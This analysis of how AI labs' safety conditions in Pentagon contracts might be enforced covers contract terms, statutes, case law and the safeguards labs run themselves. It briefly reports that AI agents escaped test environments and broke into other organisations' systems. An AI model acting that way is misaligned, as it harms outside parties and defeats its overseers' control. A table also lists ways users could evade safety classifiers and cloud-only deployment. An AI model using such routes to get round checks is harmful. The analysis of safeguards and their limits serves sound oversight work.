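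Buying a lab's consent will not always work. A lab that objects on principle may refuse any price, and one without close rivals could demand most of the 200. The parties can reduce both problems by writing exceptions into the original contract and tying them to conditions outsiders can verify, such as a model passing a published reliability test.

### Tightening a condition

Revision can also make a safety condition stricter. OpenAI's March amendment tightened the conditions on surveillance under public pressure, which, by Tillipman's account, included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. New models can also raise questions that nobody foresaw at signing. In April 2026, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Its Pentagon agreement dated from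 July 2025, so the drafters could not have written conditions for that model.

The government rarely needs a right to override the lab to tighten limits on military use, because it can restrict its own officials and a lab that wanted the limits will not object. It may need that right to require more testing if a model proves more dangerous than expected, because the lab may resist the cost and delay. A clause that fixed testing duties for the whole contract would protect the public from weaker tests, but it would also let the lab refuse stricter ones.

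In the savings version of Amador and colleagues' model, people must save a minimum amount but are free to save more, which suggests a one-sided rule for such cases. A contract could set minimum safety conditions that the government and the lab can lower only by mutual agreement. The government could add tests on its own, but it would pay the lab's extra costs. The minimum would hold until the contract ended, when either side could decline to renew it.

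## The case for statute and the case for technical control

A safety condition in a contract covers one supplier and ends when the contract does. Critics who find this too fragile have turned to law or to technical control. Tillipman wants public law to settle how the military may use AI, because she thinks a private agreement lacks the necessary accountability and durability. OpenAI signed a contract but relies heavily on safeguards that it runs itself, which can block a use however the Pentagon interprets the wording.

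### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the American system "regulation by contract", meaning that the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals between the Pentagon and individual companies. These deals get no public debate before signing. OpenAI negotiated its classified agreement in a few days, and Altman later conceded that it was "rushed". He announced the March changes to the agreement's surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on X.

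A lab's legal remedies also come too late to prevent a disputed use. Under an ordinary procurement contract, a company that objects to what the government is doing must usually keep performing and bring a claim afterwards, normally for money. A ruling may come months or years later. The lab could end the contract instead, but the use would already have happened. Tillipman adds that the administration is cutting back procurement rules that no statute requires, so more now depends on what each lab can negotiate.

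Her point about who is bound matters most for durability. A contract binds only its parties, and Altman told his staff that at least one other lab, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". No term in OpenAI's contract can prevent that. A statute that forbids the Pentagon a particular use applies no matter which company supplies the model, and also covers models the military builds itself.

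### Why a statute is harder to undo

To repeal a federal statute, both chambers of Congress must pass a new act and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a one-half chance of wanting to remove a limit. If the limit is in an executive order, the president alone decides, so the chance of removal is one half. If it is in a statute and the three decide independently, the chance falls to one eighth. The chance rises back towards one half when a single party controls all three and votes together, although the Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a bill.

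A statute therefore takes the decision away from the official who is tempted. In the worked example, a defense secretary who wants the extra 30 can rewrite a memo or a directive, but would have to persuade Congress to change a law. Courts can also order officials to obey a statute, whereas a contractor who sues over a broken agreement can usually expect only money. But someone has to bring the case, and people under secret surveillance rarely know enough to do so.

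The hurdles that make a statutory limit hard to change also make it hard to pass, and they protect only what the statute itself specifies. If Congress tells the Pentagon to write a policy, the Pentagon can generally rewrite that policy without going back to Congress.

### What Congress has done so far

Most of what Congress has enacted on military AI requires the Pentagon to report what it does. Congress usually sets these requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that it treats as must-pass. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. One requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, the policy on which OpenAI's weapons clause depends, and to give its reasons. Earlier acts required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive,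 and annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

These duties make a quiet reversal harder, but they do not prevent one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, and he needed no vote in Congress. The 2026 act also required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, but it set no minimum level of performance. The first assessments are not due until January 2028, and they cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer.

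The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 goes much further. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into statute, along with a list of prohibited uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would have to let operators intervene or shut them down, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would have an independent testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave the law in place without the means to enforce it.

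Much of the draft follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's surveillance clause forbids the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to include data bought from companies. But it exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Since agencies can often buy such data lawfully, the exception may allow the use of purchased data that the clause seems to forbid. OpenAI's March amendment has the same weakness, but this one would be written into a statute, which is hard to correct.

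The weapons clause bans lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard taken from Directive 3000.09. The bill sorts weapons into two levels by how dangerous a failure would be, but the level alone does not determine what a person has to do. The bill covers Emil Michael's example of a drone swarm approaching a base by exempting supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks by hitting equipment. Another exemption lets the secretary field a weapon without continuous human monitoring if it has proved safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary must notify Congress first, and any defence committee can block the exemption within 30 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot veto executive action except by passing a law, so this power might not survive a legal challenge.

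The bill would also leave the main review with the under secretary for research and engineering, the post that Michael held during the dispute with Anthropic. A new administration would still have to conduct the review, but the new president could appoint a different under secretary, who might judge differently.

The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon update its own weapons policies, including Directive 3000.09. That leaves far more of the content to the Pentagon than the Senate draft does. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, when the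 Senate still had only a committee draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after a year or two, which would make Congress revisit them as the technology changes. Expiry reduces the risk of locking in a bad rule, but it gives up most of the durability that makes a statute attractive, because opponents can end a limit by blocking its renewal rather than assembling a majority to repeal it.

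Congress is also considering whether to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, into law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with at most $10 million in 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

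Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and would help it recruit. That protection has some value, since the White House removed a new head of CAISI after four days in April. But the centre tests models under voluntary agreements, and no lab or agency has a legal duty to act on its findings. The bill would largely let CAISI continue its present work, so an administration could still ignore the centre.

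### Laws in the states and the European Union

California and New York have passed laws that address AI labs' temptation to abandon their own promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can enforce that pledge with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although this is a small sum for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer. A lab can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives labs 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

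Neither state can tell the Pentagon how to use a model, and a federal law could override both states' AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of an override then tried to add one to the defence bill for fiscal 2026, but dropped the idea shortly before the bill passed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

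In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a bipartisan draft that was the next attempt. It would override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Frontier labs would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats found the override too broad, and Transformer reports that this all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The state laws have survived so far, but the labs cannot be sure they will last.

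The European Union's AI Act has much wider reach, and changing it requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments. Those bodies nevertheless agreed in 2026 to postpone many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The duties were due in August 2026, but most will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The delay penalised companies that had prepared early, because they had already paid for compliance that their rivals could put off. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to the labs and had applied since August 2025.

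The European delay shows the risk of passing laws that take effect years later. Lawmakers can take credit for a strict rule when they pass it, but the costs come later, so the companies that will bear them have time to lobby. People also lose less when a duty meant to protect them is postponed before it begins than when one they already rely on is repealed. Even a fully enforced AI Act would not settle a dispute like Anthropic's, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

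### Safeguards the lab runs itself

A lab that keeps control of its model can act without waiting for a legislature or a court. OpenAI criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and said its own approach gave better protection. It kept "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around the model. Tillipman considers this perhaps the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it could stop a use as it happens. In *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* she suggested it might restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written bans Anthropic wanted.

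| Safeguard | How it works | What it could stop | How a user might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | The model stays on servers, and users send it requests over a network | Running the model inside a drone or missile that has to work without a connection | Send the model's output to a weapon over a data link, or put a different model on board |
| Classifiers | Separate programs screen the model's use for forbidden purposes, and OpenAI updates them | Requests that plainly ask for a forbidden use | Split a task into harmless-looking steps, or leave out its purpose |
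| Cleared staff | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government | Uses whose purpose is clear only from their context | Keep the staff out of a programme, or withdraw their clearances |

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its signals, but less convincing for one with a reliable connection. A model in the cloud can also influence lethal decisions without controlling a weapon. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system. A person may still approve each target, but cloud-only deployment does not ensure this.

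Classifiers have to find a few forbidden requests among a great many permitted ones. Suppose users send a million requests and 100 of them are for forbidden surveillance. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If it blocks everything it flags, it will interrupt thousands of legitimate tasks, and the Pentagon could fairly complain. If it only alerts staff, they must review about 106 alarms for each real case, and the surveillance may be over before they reach it. These figures are invented, but any imperfect filter has this difficulty when misuse is rare.

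A classifier may also lack the facts it needs. A request to summarise one person's movements might be worded identically whether that person is a foreign spy or an American for whom no court has issued a warrant. Cleared staff can ask what a project is for, which a classifier usually cannot. But the government decides which secrets they see, and their clearances bar them from telling the press about classified abuses. They can alert OpenAI's cleared managers, who can then raise the matter with the Pentagon or cut off the service.

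Even imperfect monitoring makes a contract stronger. OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, whereas Amodei did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a particular airstrike. In the worked example, an even chance of collecting a penalty of 50 did not deter the government. If monitoring raised that chance to 80 per cent, the expected penalty would be 40, more than the 30 at stake, so the government would do better to keep its promise.

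### What a determined customer could do

The Pentagon could demand that OpenAI remove a safeguard. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI controls filters that might block some of them. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail in a conflict, and the published terms do not settle this. Hegseth's January memo, which calls for models free from usage policies, favours the Pentagon's side. OpenAI can refuse, and says it would, but its full discretion also allows it to agree. Outsiders might never hear of the change, because a lab can adjust a filter without amending a contract. Tillipman's main complaint about AI purchasing is that the government has failed to secure adequate transparency and audit rights, so the government must also rely partly on what the lab chooses to disclose.

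If OpenAI refused, the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Suppose OpenAI's model with its safeguards is worth 120 to the Pentagon, a rival's model without them is worth 130, and switching costs 20. The Pentagon stays, because switching would yield a net value of only 110. If the rival's model improves to 145, switching yields 125 and the Pentagon leaves. OpenAI would still have full control of its model, but the Pentagon would no longer use it. Altman seemed to accept this when he told staff he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, which would encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

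The Pentagon could also run a model on its own hardware. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer cannot monitor that copy, update its filters or switch it off. The Pentagon has fewer of these models to choose from than most users do, because the 2026 defence act bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. A lab could also agree to install its model on government machines and give up control of it. A military with such a model might use OpenAI's for routine work and its own for requests that OpenAI would block. Only a limit on the Pentagon itself, such as the prohibited uses in the Senate draft, would apply to that second model.

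### Whether Congress will act and the Pentagon will accept a veto

Pressure for federal legislation grew during the autumn of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Two months later, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Smalley also describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. The president could veto a bill, so supporters may need a two-thirds majority in each chamber, or may need to attach it to a defence bill that the president wants to sign. On either route,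 limits on the military's own use of AI could be negotiated away.

Technical control can be adopted without legislation, but only if the customer is willing to depend on a supplier that can refuse. The Pentagon called such dependence a danger when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the D.C. Circuit left it to the secretary to weigh a supplier's continuing control. The Pentagon has nonetheless accepted OpenAI's safeguards so far. Altman has told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and no public record describes OpenAI's filters blocking something that commanders badly wanted to do. Without such a case on record, people outside the company and the Pentagon cannot know whether the government has accepted a supplier's veto or has yet to face one.

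## Can a contract hold the next administration to its terms?

When the government breaks a contract, American courts usually order it to pay money and rarely order it to do what it promised. A lab that has won a safety condition therefore needs to know when it can collect, how much, and whether that amount is large enough to deter a new administration from dropping the condition.

### The promise to the savings banks

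The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the early 1980s, high interest rates ruined hundreds of American savings banks, known as thrifts. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all, so regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take them over. A buyer would normally have broken the capital rules immediately, because it was acquiring more debts than assets. The regulators let it record the shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count that asset towards its required capital. Winstar, one of three companies in the case, could write the asset off over 35 years.

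In 1989 Congress passed a statute that stopped thrifts from counting goodwill this way. Regulators then seized and liquidated the thrifts of two of the three companies for having too little capital. The third survived by raising private money. The buyers had already taken on the failed banks' debts when the rule changed, much as the lab in the worked example had already spent its 40. Congress had also learned how expensive the crisis was, as government auditors estimated by early 1989 that the insurance fund needed $85 billion.

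The justices held the government liable by seven votes to two. Justice Souter, writing for four of them, read the agreements as a kind of insurance. The regulators could not promise that Congress would keep the law unchanged, but they could promise to cover the buyers' losses if Congress changed it. Souter borrowed an example from an earlier justice, Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which a person promises that it will rain tomorrow and must pay if it doesn't, even though no one can control the weather.

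This reading explains why the remedy was money. Congress stayed free to change the law, and the thrifts did not ask to be exempt from the change. Souter also warned that if the government could escape its contracts by passing new laws, it would lose credibility in negotiations and pay more for what it buys. A lab that refuses to sign because it expects the government to break its word is an extreme case of this loss of credibility.

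### When a promise has to be unmistakable

In *Winstar* the government relied first on the unmistakability doctrine, under which it gives up sovereign power by contract only in unmistakable terms. The doctrine grew out of nineteenth-century disputes in which companies claimed that a state had promised them a monopoly or a tax exemption. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied it to the Jicarilla Apache Tribe, which had leased land to oil companies and later taxed the oil they produced. The leases set royalties but did not mention taxes, and the Court refused to infer from silence that the tribe had given up its power to tax.

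Souter confined the doctrine to contracts that a court could not enforce without blocking a sovereign power. Refunding a company's tax has the same effect as exempting it, so a company claiming the refund must point to unmistakable words in its contract. But a firm that sells food to the army needs no special wording to collect damages if the army breaks the contract.

A safety condition in an AI contract looks more like the food order. If the Pentagon promises not to use one company's model for mass surveillance, it keeps whatever legal power it has to conduct surveillance with other tools. Government lawyers could argue that waging war is a sovereign power and that the condition restricts how the military wages it. That argument is stronger against a lab asking a court to forbid a use than against one seeking compensation.

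Justice Scalia and two colleagues reached the same result in *Winstar* for a different reason. They thought the doctrine did apply, but they treated it as a common-sense presumption that governments do not ordinarily agree to limit their own powers, and found that the thrifts had overcome it by proving a clear promise. An explicit ban like Anthropic's would probably satisfy both groups of justices. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control. It would be less likely to pass Scalia's test, because it does not clearly promise that the policy will stay the same.

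### General acts and acts aimed at contracts

The government's other main defence is the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it as a contractor from liability for its own public and general acts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant had bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. The federal railroad authority then banned freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before the goods arrived. The Supreme Court rejected the merchant's claim, giving the government the same excuse a private seller would have had under the ban.

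The doctrine is meant to put the government in the position of a private contractor, so Souter wrote in *Winstar* that the defence fails when a substantial part of a law's impact falls on the government's own contracts. If the law is general enough, the government must still show that the law made its promise impossible to perform and that the contract had not placed this risk on the government. Only two other justices joined all of Souter's discussion of the doctrine, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most government contract disputes, treats that discussion as the core of the law.

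The sovereign acts defence can apply broadly in an emergency. In the Federal Circuit case *Conner Bros. Construction Company, Inc. v. Geren* (2008), Conner was building a headquarters for the Army Rangers at Fort Benning, Georgia, at the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The Rangers' commander closed their compound to everyone not essential to the mission, which kept Conner's workers out for 41 days while the unit prepared to leave for Afghanistan. Other contractors returned to the base within a week. The Army gave Conner more time to finish but refused its claim for $137,744. The court agreed with the Army because the commander had acted to keep the deployment secret, not to escape the contract.

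Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI contracts is harder to defend as a sovereign act. It told officials to put "any lawful use" into the contracts themselves, and the Federal Circuit has repeatedly rejected the sovereign acts defence when an act was aimed at cancelling contract rights. A commander who used a model for a purpose the contract forbade while defending a base would have a better argument. Like the order at Fort Benning, that decision would respond to a military danger and affect the contract only incidentally.

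### Refunds and unpaid debts

A company does not always have to prove what a broken promise cost it. In the Supreme Court case *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million in 1981 for leases off North Carolina. To drill, they needed permits under several statutes, one of which required the Interior Department to approve a satisfactory exploration plan within 30 days. In August 1990, two days before the companies filed their final plan, a new law barred any approval for at least 13 months. The department told the state's governor that it could not approve the plan, although the plan fully complied with the earlier requirements.

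The government argued that the companies had lost nothing, because North Carolina had objected to the drilling and could have stopped it anyway. Eight of the nine justices thought this was irrelevant, because the companies wanted their payments back, not the profits they might have made. When one side commits a serious breach, the other can recover what it has handed over, even if the contract would have lost it money.

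A lab could try the same claim. In the worked example, a refund of more than 20 would make its threat to leave credible. The lab would have to show that its work had benefited the government, perhaps because the military was already using the adapted model. It must also show that the safety condition was central to the bargain, so that breaking it was a serious breach. It would help if the contract stated that the lab signed because of the condition. The oil companies had an easier case because they had paid in cash, and nobody could dispute its value.

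*Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) concerned a promise in a statute. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 said that the government "shall pay" insurers part of their losses during the first three years of its new insurance markets. Congress later barred the health department from using its main funds for these payments, which left insurers about $12 billion short. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the government still owed the money, because Congress had withheld the funds without repealing the promise, and that insurers could sue to collect it.

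So a later Congress cannot cancel this kind of debt merely by declining to fund it. But the insurers won because the statute promised them specific payments. If Congress required the Pentagon to test AI models and later refused to pay for the tests, a lab could not point to any sum the government owed it.

### Ending the contract instead of breaking it

A new administration can often avoid a breach by terminating the contract for convenience. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the court read a termination clause into a military housing contract that did not contain one, because procurement regulations required it. A lab with an ordinary procurement contract therefore may not be protected even if the government agrees to delete the clause.

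Courts have put some limits on the government's power to end contracts for convenience. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), a company had won a Navy contract that included pest control. The Navy knew when it signed that it could get the pest control done more cheaply elsewhere, and it never gave the company any of that work. When the company sued, the government argued that it owed nothing for lost profits because it could have ended that part of the contract for convenience. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that the government would not have promised anything if it could make a promise it already knew it would not keep and then escape without paying.

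Some of the *Torncello* judges would have allowed termination only when circumstances had changed since signing. The Federal Circuit declined to adopt that requirement in *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Krygoski to demolish buildings at an abandoned airfield in Michigan, then found far more asbestos than it had estimated. The Corps ended the contract and sought new bids. The court upheld the termination and confined *Torncello* to cases in which the government never intended to honour the contract or otherwise acted in bad faith.

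These rules protect a lab least when new officials take over. A new defense secretary who sincerely disagrees with a predecessor's safety condition has an honest reason to end the contract. *Torncello* would help only if the lab could prove that the officials who signed the contract planned from the start to drop the condition once the lab had done its work. Officials seldom record such a plan, and courts presume they act in good faith.

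Termination is also cheap. Suppose a contract has a price of 100, with 80 in costs and 20 in profit, and the government ends it when the work is half done. Under termination for convenience, the supplier receives the 40 it has spent and 10 in profit on the completed half, a total of 50. If the government breaches the contract instead, damages should put the supplier where full performance would have left it, so it receives the 40 it has spent and the full profit of 20, a total of 60. Breach therefore costs the government 10 more than termination for convenience.

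More generally, if f is the share of the work completed, termination pays 100f and breach pays 80f + 20. The difference is 20(1 − f), which shrinks as the work proceeds.

| Work completed | Payment on termination | Damages for breach | Extra cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| One quarter | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| One half | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Nine tenths | 90 | 92 | 2 |

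These figures leave out closing costs and the expense of a lawsuit. Neither payment restores the safety condition. The lab gets its 50 or 60, and the government can buy another model from a company that accepts any lawful use.

The government might instead keep the lab's model, go on paying for it, and ignore the condition. The lab would still earn its full profit, so damages based on lost profit would be zero. The loss of 80 in the worked example comes from damage to the lab's reputation, staff departures and harm to other people. A court will compensate the lab only for its own losses, which excludes harm to other people, and only if the lab can prove them with reasonable certainty and the parties could have foreseen them. The government could therefore owe much less than the 30 it gained by dropping the condition.

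The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a sum to be paid for each breach. Courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is meant to punish. A figure somewhat above 30 might pass that test and would also deter the breach. Officials generally cannot promise open-ended payments that Congress has not funded, so the contract would need a fixed amount or a cap.

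### What changes under an OT agreement

Tillipman explains that in an Other Transaction (OT) agreement, even the right to terminate exists only if the parties negotiated it. A court would therefore have less reason to do what the court did in *Christian* and add a termination clause that the parties had left out. A lab with enough bargaining power could limit the grounds for termination, or require a larger payment if the government terminated because the lab refused to give up a safety condition.

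Disputes over OT agreements are also handled differently. Under the Contract Disputes Act, an ordinary contractor sends its claim to the official in charge of the contract and can appeal to a specialist board or to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. OT agreements fall outside the act, so the parties can copy its procedures or write their own, for example by sending disagreements to senior officials and then to a neutral expert. If the agreement sets no procedure, a lab could probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, because that court can hear claims on any contract with the United States, but the lab might first have to argue that the agreement counts as a contract.

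A negotiated dispute procedure could do more than damages because it could take effect before the disputed use. The agreement might let the lab suspend service for that use while an expert with the right clearance decides whether the condition forbids it. The Pentagon would probably resist, given Emil Michael's fear that a supplier might interfere mid-operation, but an exception for urgent defence would partly address that concern.

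OT agreements may also weaken deterrence because of how damages are paid. Court awards against the government usually come out of a permanent Treasury fund. The Contract Disputes Act requires the agency at fault to repay that fund, but only for awards under the act, so an agency that broke an OT agreement might leave the Treasury with the whole cost. The officials who broke the promise may also have left long before anyone pays. The litigation over the Navy's cancelled A-12 aircraft lasted more than twenty years.

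### Why judges rarely put the terms back

A lab that cares about its safety condition would rather have a court order the government to obey it than award damages. Federal district courts can set aside unlawful agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that act does not let them award damages against the government or grant relief that another statute forbids. The Tucker Act sends contract claims to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has little power to order an agency to carry out a contract. Two emergency Supreme Court orders in 2025 made it harder to get around this division between the courts.

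*Department of Education v. California* concerned teacher-training grants. The department had ended 104 of 109 grants in two programmes, in nearly identical letters saying the grants no longer matched its priorities. Eight states sued, and a district judge temporarily ordered the department to restore their grants and keep paying. In April 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. The majority thought the government would probably succeed in arguing that the judge was enforcing a contractual duty to pay, and that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that this reasoning was "at the least under-developed, and very possibly wrong".

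Two weeks later, *Overcoming the Tucker Act After Department of Education v. California* (Jacobson and Lewis, 2025) argued that people could still challenge some terminations in district court. In August the Supreme Court took up the issue again in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). The agency had issued guidance against funding research on certain subjects, including diversity and gender identity, and then ended many existing grants. A district judge struck down both the guidance and the terminations.

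Four justices would have left the whole judgment in force and four would have suspended all of it, so Justice Barrett's vote decided the outcome. She concluded that the challenge to the guidance belonged in district court and the challenges to the grant terminations in the Court of Federal Claims. Striking down the guidance would not restore any grant. She accepted that researchers might have to bring one case after the other, because a federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit based on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere.

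On this approach, a lab could ask a district court to strike down a general instruction such as Hegseth's memo, and sue separately for money over its own contract. Striking down the memo would not restore a safety condition that officials had already removed. The challenge to the memo might also fail, since Barrett doubted whether internal guidance was the kind of final decision that courts can review.

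The lab could argue that the orders don't govern its case, because both disputes were about payments and it wants only to end a forbidden use. The government would answer that the right to stop that use comes entirely from the contract, so the Tucker Act still applies. Both orders were also preliminary, and neither involved a limit on how an agency uses a product. Still, a lab that relied on getting its condition reinstated would be taking a considerable risk.

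### Can the parties freeze the law?

These rules matter for OpenAI's claim that its contract fixed the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. Howard and Versweyveld think the contract's terms change with the law, and they cite a 1911 Supreme Court case. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court refused to make the railway honour its promise. Howard and Versweyveld also cite a Mississippi lottery company that lost its right to operate when the state banned lotteries a year after granting its charter.

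In *Winstar*, one thrift's contract required it to comply with "all applicable statutes", which the justices took to include statutes passed later. Howard and Versweyveld cite this as further support for reading OpenAI's phrase "consistent with applicable law" the same way. They doubt that even a clause freezing the law as it stood at signing would help, because it would conflict with the sovereign acts doctrine, which the Federal Circuit considers part of every government contract. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the experts they consulted did not know of one in American government procurement.

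These arguments are strong against a contract that tries to stop Congress from changing the law, but a safety condition does not have to do that. In the railway and lottery cases, lawmakers had banned what the contract promised, so nobody could legally keep the promise. OpenAI is instead concerned that the rules will become looser. If Congress or the Pentagon permits more autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can still obey the law while keeping OpenAI's model out of them. A promise to keep the model out restricts one agency's use of one product and leaves Congress free to change the law.

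The same point weakens the sovereign acts defence. The government has to show that its general act made the promise impossible to perform, and a rule that permits a use does not force anyone to adopt it. If Congress ordered the Pentagon to use OpenAI's model in a forbidden way, the Pentagon would have to obey, and OpenAI could seek damages as the thrifts did. Howard and Versweyveld object that the Pentagon would be unlikely to support a law that contradicted its own contract, which would in practice keep the law from changing. Souter acknowledged in *Winstar* that a duty to pay damages could discourage new regulation by raising its cost, but he still enforced the agreements.

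The wording of these contracts also helps OpenAI more than Howard and Versweyveld acknowledge. In *Winstar*, the clause about applicable statutes required the thrift to obey the 1989 law, but Souter found that it did not stop the thrift from suing over the government's own broken promise. He also relied on the contract's incorporation of the regulations in force at signing. In *Mobil*, the leases were subject to future regulations under certain named statutes and to "all other applicable" regulations. Because the leases expressly mentioned future regulations under the named statutes, the Supreme Court read the general phrase as covering only regulations that already existed.

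Comparing clauses in this way can hurt OpenAI as well. Only the sentence on testing gives a date for the Pentagon's directive, so a court could conclude that the parties knew how to freeze a rule as of a particular date and chose not to for the weapons limit.

The closest precedent for tying a contract to a dated policy comes from the space shuttle. In December 1985, NASA agreed to use its best efforts to launch ten satellites for the satellite company Hughes by September 1994. *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. U.S.* (Federal Circuit, 1993) describes two clauses in tension. One tied launch scheduling to a presidential policy dated 6 August 1982, while the other made NASA's services subject to American law and published policy in general. Challenger exploded in January 1986, and that August President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites.

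The trial court sided with the government, reasoning that the general clause made the contract subject to changes in policy. The appeals court reversed, holding that the specific clause with its dated policy prevailed over the general one, according to Lexplug's summary, *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. The United States*. In *Winstar*, the Supreme Court later described the agreement as a promise to bear the cost of a new launch policy, not a promise to keep the old one. A contract can therefore leave the government free to change the rules in force at signing but make it pay if it does. *Conner Bros.* cites the *Hughes* decision when it calls the sovereign acts doctrine inherent in every government contract, so the doctrine does not stop the parties from deciding who pays.

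Whether OpenAI's contract protects it against later rule changes depends on text the company has not published. Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology that the contract could hold the government to earlier standards even if Congress amended surveillance law or the Pentagon revised its directive. To do that, the contract would have to incorporate those rules as they stood on a particular date.

Hughes' victory also had limits. In *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States* (2001), the Federal Circuit upheld damages of $102.7 million, fifteen years after Reagan's announcement. The sum covered the extra cost of using other rockets for the five satellites that NASA would probably have launched in time. The contract excluded lost revenue and profits, and the court awarded no interest for the years before judgment. Hughes could buy launches elsewhere and claim the difference in price,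 but a lab has no comparable difference to claim, because no other supplier can sell it the Pentagon's promise not to use its model for surveillance.

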